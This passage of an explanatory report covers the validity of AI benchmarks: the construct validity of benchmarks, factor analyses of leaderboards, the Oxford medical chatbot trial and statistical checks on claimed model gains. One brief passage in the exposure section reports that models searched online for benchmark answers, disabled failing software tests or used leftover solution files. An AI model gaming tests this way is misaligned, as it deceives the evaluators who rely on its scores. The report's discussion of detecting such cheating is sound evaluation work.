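Many of the weaknesses arise before anyone writes an item. Only 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". So only about four papers in ten gave an uncontested definition. Without an agreed definition, it is unclear which items belong in the test, and two benchmarks for "reasoning" may measure different things.

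Benchmark makers often chose items for convenience. They used only data that was easy to get in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and used such data for part of the test in another 27.0%. Raji and colleagues criticised this practice in suites like GLUE. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0% of the papers used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty to compare models. In the rest, readers can't tell whether the first-placed model was better than the second or just luckier. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

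These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate at best, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts can easily disagree about whether a definition is contested, so the 47.8% could have been quite different with other reviewers. It is easier to tell whether a paper contains a statistical test, and the 16% share is so low that some misclassification would hardly matter. A benchmark may also be good even if its paper omits evidence of validity, since others may supply that evidence later.

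Together, the surveys make it unlikely that the famous cases are exceptions. The tests that developers cite often have known faults, and people who build new tests often work in ways that lead to such faults. Neither survey measured how much the faults distort scores. That requires an item-by-item audit, which only a few benchmarks have had.

### Why rankings may survive bad scores

Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms but still thinks benchmarks have worked. In his essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he points out that, according to statistical theory, researchers should have kept test data locked away. Instead, they put it on the internet, and thousands of groups tuned their models to it for years. That should have ruined the tests, but he explains the field's progress by arguing that the rankings remained sound even though the scores did not.

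The evidence comes from image recognition. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures from only ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, yet popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

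In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues made several versions of the rebuilt ImageNet test by choosing photographs in different ways. On an easier version, with credit if the right label was among a model's five best guesses, the 13 leading models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points, compared with losses of 11 to 14% in the main comparison. The size of the drop therefore depended heavily on the choice of photographs and the scoring rule. The ranking hardly changed, with none of the 13 moving more than one place even though many of them were nearly tied.

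A likely reason is that the ImageNet models had all learned from the same training data, so a harder set of photographs was harder for all of them and their scores fell together. The SQuAD systems had also trained on one shared set of questions, and their ranking held up well on new text. General-purpose language models have no common training set, so their training prepares some of them better than others for a given test.

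*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers some evidence for this explanation. The same language models ranked differently on GSM8K than on MathQA, another set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, without a separate training set, to familiarize every model with each task before testing it. The two rankings agreed much better after this preparation. The rankings on GSM8K and on a set of altered GSM8K problems agreed both before and after it.

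Hardt's argument therefore applies only partly to language models. It is strong when systems have had the same preparation for a single task, but weaker for the usual comparison of finished products from different companies. Hardt says that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to rankings that combine many tasks, and that the problem grows as the tasks become more varied.

### One ability or many

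Leaderboards that cover many models show how closely benchmarks agree on the models' rankings. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. The rank correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64, where 1 would mean that both tasks put the models in the same order. It ranged from 0.11, for a sports task and one about working out who is lying, to 0.93, for two tasks that both involve looking up facts in a list. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve newer benchmarks, using 96 model configurations from the leaderboard of the company Artificial Analysis in July 2026.

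The tests agree partly because almost any test will place a very large model above a tiny one, just as almost any translation metric will give a terrible system a low score. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's parameter count, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of similar size, results on one test are therefore likely to be a worse guide to results on another than the 0.64 correlation suggests.

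Both studies use factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to find a few hidden abilities behind many test results. In its basic form it assumes that

B = LF + E

Here B holds each model's score on each task, F holds each model's level on each hidden ability (or factor), L gives how much each task depends on each factor, and E is error. A program looks for the values of L and F that best reproduce the correlations between tasks. It doesn't label the factors, so researchers have to name them by looking at which tasks depend on each one.

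With this basic form, Kearns found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. Earlier researchers had called such a factor a general ability, but Kearns thinks it mainly stands in for model size, because size accounts for 47% of the differences in the factor. However, a real general ability would also be correlated with size if larger models are better at most things, so the correlation can't show which description is right.

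Kearns then let size influence the factors directly and allowed scores to rise in an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first seems to involve counting and simple rules, the second reasoning and some feel for language, and the third keeping track of changes over many steps. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no role for size produced almost the same three factors, so the curve, rather than the correction for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The new method also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

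Zhu tested whether the "economic" benchmarks now included in leaderboards, which imitate paid work, measure something that exam-style tests miss. The study used four: GDPval, with tasks from various professions, a version of Terminal-Bench, and two tests of agents that deal with customers. If they measured something different, they should form a factor of their own, but by the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, they did not. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and it was closely associated with the date of a model's release. Correcting for the date lowered its share to 59.6%, but with so few models the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to more than 30 percentage points.

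A second test had a different result. Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the differences between models, while three factors derived from them accounted for 81%, so the average loses some information. However, the three factors also predicted the ordinary benchmarks better than the average did, so the lost information is not specific to economic work. With prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well, the average did better than the three factors.

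These benchmarks have good convergent validity but poor discriminant validity, since scores on tests with very different names agree almost as much as scores on tests with similar ones. A high score on an economic benchmark is mostly evidence that a model is recent and generally strong. It is less useful than the benchmark's name implies for judging whether the model is particularly suited to paid work. Zhu suggests comparing models released at about the same time, so that the general trend doesn't hide the differences a buyer cares about.

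### Joining benchmarks on one scale

If most benchmarks largely agree, it makes sense to combine them, and combining them also offers a way around saturation. A 2019 model with a GLUE score and a 2026 model with a SWE-bench score have no test in common. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index places such models on one scale with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The method gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

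score of m on b = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

This is the same kind of curve used for Chatbot Arena's ratings, with benchmarks in place of rival models. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make the two comparable.

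Here is an invented example in which both slopes are 1:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

The step from 50% to 88% on the old test and the step from 27% to 73% on the new test each correspond to 2 units of capability. Model C is therefore 4 units ahead of Model A, although the two never took the same test. Ho and colleagues linked 38 benchmarks and 179 models in this way, according to Zhu. Their capability estimates rise in a roughly straight line over time, although the method uses no information about dates or computing power.

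The result depends on several assumptions, and the one about slopes is the easiest to miss. If the slope of the new test were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put C only one unit ahead of B. To estimate a slope, the program needs several models with scores on the new test and known distances from one another on other tests, so results are unreliable for a new benchmark with few such models.

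An error in the test that links two generations of models also shifts the estimates for every later model. Suppose that model B had seen some of the old test's items in training and would have scored 73% on unseen ones, not 88%. B would then be only 1 unit ahead of A, and C would be 3 units ahead of A, not 4. The simple form of the curve also rises to 100%, although many benchmarks have a lower noise ceiling.

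The straight line also needs careful reading, because the formula counts a rise from 50% to 88% as much as a rise from 88% to 98%. Treating these as equal amounts of progress is a convention, and a different formula could show progress speeding up or slowing down. The order of the models would depend much less on this choice. Zhu describes a similar pattern in a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998) but shifted the index considerably.

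Finally, the method assumes one number is enough to describe a model. The factor studies suggest this is a fair approximation for tracking the field as a whole but a poor one for choosing a model for a particular job. Two models with the same score on the index may have opposite strengths. The index also can't include abilities that benchmarks rarely measure.

### From the test to the user

All the predictions so far are from one test to another, so they can't show whether scores predict anything outside testing. Few studies have checked this. Two that have are METR's comparison of SWE-bench results with software maintainers' verdicts and a randomised trial at Oxford.

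Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. In one of the ten scenarios, the symptoms pointed to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

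| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbots alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A language model playing the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the chatbots | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. Many participants left out important symptoms, so the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Even when they did, participants often failed to pick it out, since the chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average and only about a third of these were right. The chatbots were also inconsistent: when two people described the symptoms of the brain bleed in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to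 lie down in a dark room.

To see whether a benchmark could have predicted this, the researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The chatbots mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, chatbots scored above 80% on MedQA while their users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of that gap, because some conditions had very few questions (six for tinnitus, ten for the brain bleed), so chance could hide a real connection.

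The simulated patients, a common proposal for making benchmarks more realistic, got much better results than real people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions had no detectable relation to that of real participants using the same chatbot in the same scenario.

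A MedQA score is poor evidence that a chatbot helps the public, because that also depends on asking the right questions and giving advice that people can follow. These results don't count against MedQA as a test of medical knowledge, which the chatbots evidently had. The participants were not ill, however, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or pay more attention to the answer.

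The trial took place in 2024, and its chatbots are far behind those of late 2026. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, but the researchers could not say whether higher benchmark scores would bring better results for users. The trial also doesn't test Hardt's claim about rankings. With only three chatbots and small differences between their users' results, it can't show whether the model with the best exam score also helps people most.

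## What to check before trusting a reported gain

Suppose a company announces that its new model reasons better than its old one and has overtaken human experts. The evidence is a test of 500 questions with fixed answers, on which the new model scored 82%, the old model 80% and the experts 81%. The company, the test and the numbers are invented, but many real announcements look like this. A reader can put it through six checks:

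| Check | What to ask for | What would sink the claim | If the company won't say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The number of items that only the new model got right, and the number that only the old one did | The two numbers are close | Treat a lead of less than 5 points on 500 items as a tie |
| Items | An audit of the answer key | The lead disappears on the sound items | Don't rely on a lead smaller than the error rate found in similar tests |
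| Equal conditions | Prompts, tools, reasoning settings, attempts and versions tried, for both models | The lead disappears when both models run with the same setup | Credit the gain to the model and its setup together |
| Exposure | A search of the training data, and scores on new items | The lead disappears on new items of equal difficulty | Treat a score on a public test as an upper estimate |
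| Wording | What the metric rewards, and who the experts were | The claim covers more than the test measured | Reduce the claim to "scored higher on this test" |
| Outside evidence | Results from real work or real users | A large enough study finds no benefit | Draw no conclusion about usefulness |

### Chance

The new model got 410 items right and the old one 400. Two equally good models could produce this result if the 500 items happened to suit one of them. The standard error shows how large such accidents tend to be. For a share s of correct answers on n items it is √(s(1 − s)/n), which gives 1.7 points for the new model and 1.8 for the old one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two as follows when the runs are treated as independent:

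SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 2.5 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true difference could be anything from −2.9 to +6.9 points.

This margin of error applies to a claim about similar questions in general. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), which presents a study by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of questions like them. If each model always gave the same answer to a given question, the 410 to 400 lead would be exact for these 500 items and would need no margin of error. The claim that one model "reasons better" still needs one because it covers more than those items. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

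The calculation above also wastes information by ignoring that both models answered the same items. Items that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. If the models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 154 items. Suppose they disagree on only 30, of which the new model alone got 20 right and the old model alone got 10. The other 470 items don't favour either model. If a fair coin were tossed 30 times, the result would be at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about 10% of the time, which gives a two-sided p of 0.10. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues describe in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) as the standard test for this purpose.

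Pairing the answers in this way cuts the standard error of the difference from 2.5 points to 1.1. The fewer items the models disagree on, the stronger the evidence from the same gain of ten items:

| Only the new model right | Only the old model right | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 55 | 45 | 0.37 |
| 82 | 72 | 0.47 |

Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if p is below 0.05, so the invented gain is not significant. That doesn't mean the models are equally good. The new model is still the better bet for a customer who can switch at no cost, but the company has not shown that it is better.

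### How many items a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. When each model answers each item once, Miller's formula for the number of items reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the item-by-item differences between the models. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. In the example V is about 0.06 and δ is 0.02, so the company would need about 1,170 items. With 500, it would miss a real 2-point gain more than half the time. In Miller's example, where the models agree less, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 items. Miller suggests at least 1,000 items for new tests.

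A small test also exaggerates the gains it detects. If the models disagree on 30 items, the new model must get at least 21 of them right for its gain to be significant, which amounts to 2.4 points. If the true gain were 1 point, any significant gain would be more than twice the true one. Card and colleagues expected this problem on the smaller GLUE tasks. On MRPC, they estimated that a new system would need a lead of 1.6 points over the best existing one for the test to detect the difference reliably, while papers claiming a record there reported an average gain of 0.6. On the much larger QQP, the figures were 0.1 and 0.4. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues estimated that only about half of the improvements would have passed one.

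### Repeated runs, related items and very small tests

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may pass an item today and fail it tomorrow. Miller splits the uncertainty of a score into two parts:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Part of the variance in a benchmark score comes from differences in the model's average success between items, and the rest comes from differences between its runs on the same item. More runs shrink only the second part. If the items' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, two runs per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Five runs on 500 items therefore give a less precise score than one run on 2,500. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier scores, because doing so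 changes the model's behaviour and can increase the first part of the variance.

Related items, such as questions about the same passage, provide less information than the same number of independent items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the 500 invented items came from 50 passages, the new model's 20 wins might come from only three or four passages, and the coin calculation would greatly overstate the evidence.

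On small tests, the usual error bars are unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that, with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero by the usual formula, as if it could never fail. The paper recommends Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 84% to 100%. The problem hardly affects a total over 500 items, but companies often divide such totals into subjects with 20 or 30 items each.

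### Faulty items

If 5% of the answer key is wrong, the test has 25 faulty items, and the new model's net gain is only ten. If both models are marked wrong on all 25, the lead doesn't change. But if eight of the 30 disagreements are on faulty items, and the new model gave the key's wrong answer on seven of those and the old model on one, the split on the sound items is 13 to 9. Tossing a fair coin 22 times would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the result is no longer evidence of a gain.

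Auditors can check the comparison by reviewing only 110 of the 500 items. These are the 30 that only one model got right and the 80 that both failed, where one model's correct answer may have been marked wrong because of an error in the key. They can skip the 390 items that both models got right, because both gave the same answer and correcting the key would change their scores equally. The auditors should not know which model gave which answer. This shortcut works only for items with a single fixed answer. When software tests do the grading, two different patches can both pass although only one is right.

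Auditors can also use language models' results to decide which questions to check first. The statistical models in the NIST study estimate each question's difficulty from the results of 22 language models, and an unexpected estimate can point to a faulty question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty levels that the questions' writers had assigned. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the writers' labels may be wrong.

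If a benchmark hasn't been audited, a reader has to estimate its error rate from similar tests. Given the audits of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, 5% is a modest assumption for exam questions.

### Equal conditions

Small differences in setup can produce a 2-point gain. Suppose the old model solves each of 50 items about half the time. A second attempt at each would give it about 12 more correct answers, which is more than the new model's lead. If the company gave the new model two attempts and compared its score with an old single-attempt score, it measured the value of a second attempt.

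*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from government institutes in the ten member countries and regions of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It requires the same scoring rules for every model. Evaluators who want to find each model's best performance may tune prompts and settings separately, since a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. They should then report what they tried and discarded, how much reasoning they allowed, and which provider ran the model, because some providers run degraded versions.

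Tuning must use different items from the final test. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score, but it says the absolute number of items matters more. On the invented 500-item test, that split would leave 100 to 150 items for the comparison and roughly double the standard error of the difference. A company with so few items would do better to tune on a different test.

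The number of versions tried matters for the same reason as on Chatbot Arena. Suppose the company tested ten equally good versions of the new model, and each pair of versions disagreed on about 30 items. The best of the ten would score about 1.2 points above their average by luck, more than half the reported gain. A company can also choose which tests to report. If it compares two equally good models on 20 unrelated tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant gain for the new model. A reader should therefore ask for all the results, including those the company left out of its announcement.

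### Exposure to the test

Very little memorisation can produce a 2-point gain. On a 500-item benchmark, a model that would solve 80% of unseen items needs to have memorised only 50 answers.

The best check, as with GSM8K, is to run both models on new items of equal difficulty. The new set has to be large enough, because with 200 items a real gain of 2 points would often fail to appear, and the lack of a lead would be weak evidence against the reported gain. Searching the training data for test items is cheaper for the company that trained the model, but less conclusive.

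Models with access to tools can also find answers during the test. The International Network lists cases of models searching online for benchmark answers, disabling failing software tests or finding solution files left on the computer. It recommends scanning the records of each run for cheating and cutting off internet access unless the task needs it. Readers can't do either themselves. If the company releases nothing, the most useful substitute is a test that appeared after the model was finished.

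### The wording of the claim

The announcement makes two claims that go beyond the scores. The first is that the new model "reasons better". The metric counts final answers, so a reader should ask what kinds of error caused the old model's 100 failures. If 12 of them were correct answers in a format that the scoring program could not read, the new model may have improved only at following formatting instructions. When a language model grades the answers, the International Network wants evaluators to compare that model's grades with human grades on a representative sample.

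The second claim is that the model has overtaken human experts. If the experts answered 100 of the 500 items and got 81 right, the Wilson interval for their score runs from 72% to 87%, and the model's 82% is well within it. Even a precise baseline would support the claim only if the people tested were real experts, had enough time and worked under comparable conditions. SuperGLUE's human baselines often did not meet these requirements.

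A company might also call its model "reliable", but an average from one run can't support that claim. Consider one model that always solves the same 82% of items and another that has an 82% chance of solving each item. Both should score about 82% on a single run. Over five runs, the first solves 82% of the items every time, while the second does so for only about 37%. Users of the second model could not learn which tasks to avoid giving it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for several runs per task for this reason. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times with 14 leading models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They add that 90% accuracy may be enough for a tool whose work a person checks, but not for one that works unattended. Their findings are preliminary and come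 from a few benchmarks for agents, so they are a reason to check a new model's reliability but not to assume that it is unreliable.

### Evidence from outside the test

A gain of 2 points, if real, means one more success in every 50 tasks like those on the test. Whether it helps anyone depends on things the test leaves out, as the software maintainers' reviews and the Oxford medical trial showed. An uplift study gives the most direct evidence of whether it does, by comparing how well people do a task with the AI system and with what they would otherwise use, such as a search engine. In November 2026, NIST published draft guidance on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.

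A customer can also try both models on its own work. This avoids most doubts about relevance and exposure, but the result could still be due to chance. If the models disagree as rarely as on the invented test, 50 of the customer's tasks will produce about three disagreements. Even if the new model wins all three, p is 0.25, so a trial of this size can't confirm a 2-point gain. It can reveal a large difference, or a kind of mistake that the customer can't accept, and these may matter more for a purchasing decision.

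### Eight recommendations for people who build tests

Many of the checks are easier if the test's makers have prepared for them. Bean and colleagues turned their review of 445 benchmarks into eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K:

| Recommendation | What the makers should do | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State exactly what the test covers and leaves out | Names its aim and its task, but doesn't separate reading from reasoning |
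| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills, such as following a format | Its makers gave their models a calculator but didn't build one into the test |
| Construct a representative dataset | Sample from the whole range of the task and include variations | Has varied, checked problems, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Name the older source and compare results with it | Reuses nothing |
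| Prepare for contamination | Check for leaks and hold back some items | Needs hidden items and a canary string, a unique text that makes leaks easier to find |
| Use statistical methods | Justify the number of items and report uncertainty | Is large, and its makers reported the spread over several runs |
| Conduct an error analysis | Find out whether failures come from the ability or from something else | Has none |
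| Justify construct validity | Explain why the task and metric represent the ability | Explains how it differs from older maths tests, but not how word problems relate to logical reasoning |

Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to follow all their recommendations. They suggest that benchmark developers publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item they skip. The checklist helps readers find a benchmark's weak points, but it can't replace checks on a particular gain. GSM8K does well on several of the recommendations, yet some models still scored much higher on it than on new problems. The recommendations also concern the benchmark itself, so they can't prevent a company from giving its new model a better setup than its old one.

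### Scores with an audit trail

Companies that report scores could supply much of the missing information. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score on a coding test would come with a record of how people reviewed the items and what they removed, which unstated details the grading tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some items are known to be cleaner than the rest, the record would include a second score for those.

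These checks are most needed for companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI disclosed nothing about the test's composition or vetting and gave no results for other companies' models. Without knowing the number of items, a reader can't check whether the 4.6-point gain is larger than sampling error. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points with 200 items and 0.9 points with 5,000.

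For the invented announcement, the audit trail would cover faulty items and exposure but not all of the other checks. The trail would also need to include the number of disagreements in each direction and the settings used for both models. Draft guidance from the US government partly addresses this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) introduced practices for defining, running and reporting such tests. According to the Princeton University comment, the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice, and asks for qualified claims. Because the practices are voluntary, a company with a weak result has little reason to follow them unless customers insist.

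### Costs and objections

As with FrontierCode, keeping a test private prevents leaks but also stops outsiders from looking for faults. A company can still publish some of the most useful facts without revealing anything about the test items. The company in the example could publish the numbers 20 and 10, the number of versions it tried, and the settings it used.

An independent body can hold the test data. NIST launched a programme that does this in July 2026, and it played a similar role in DARPA's evaluations in the 1980s. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers can't see the test data in advance and that the programme will begin with models that process images as well as text. Customers then have to trust the independent body's answer key instead of the company's, but the independent body doesn't sell a model.

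Money is the harder problem. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students and experienced lawyers labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. At that price, the 1,170 items needed to detect a 2-point gain would cost about $4.6 million. Specialised tests are therefore likely to stay small, and their makers should state which differences the tests are too small to detect. Repeated runs also multiply computing costs, especially for agents that work on each task for hours. The International Network leaves open which checks an evaluator with little money should do first.

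The invented case suggests doing the least expensive checks first. Once both models have been run on the test, counting their disagreements and listing the settings cost nothing. Most companies can afford an audit of 110 items. New items and studies with real users cost far more, and they are worth paying for only if the gain has passed the cheaper checks and someone's decision depends on it. The 2-point gain fails the first check, the count of disagreements, so the company should begin by running both models on more items.
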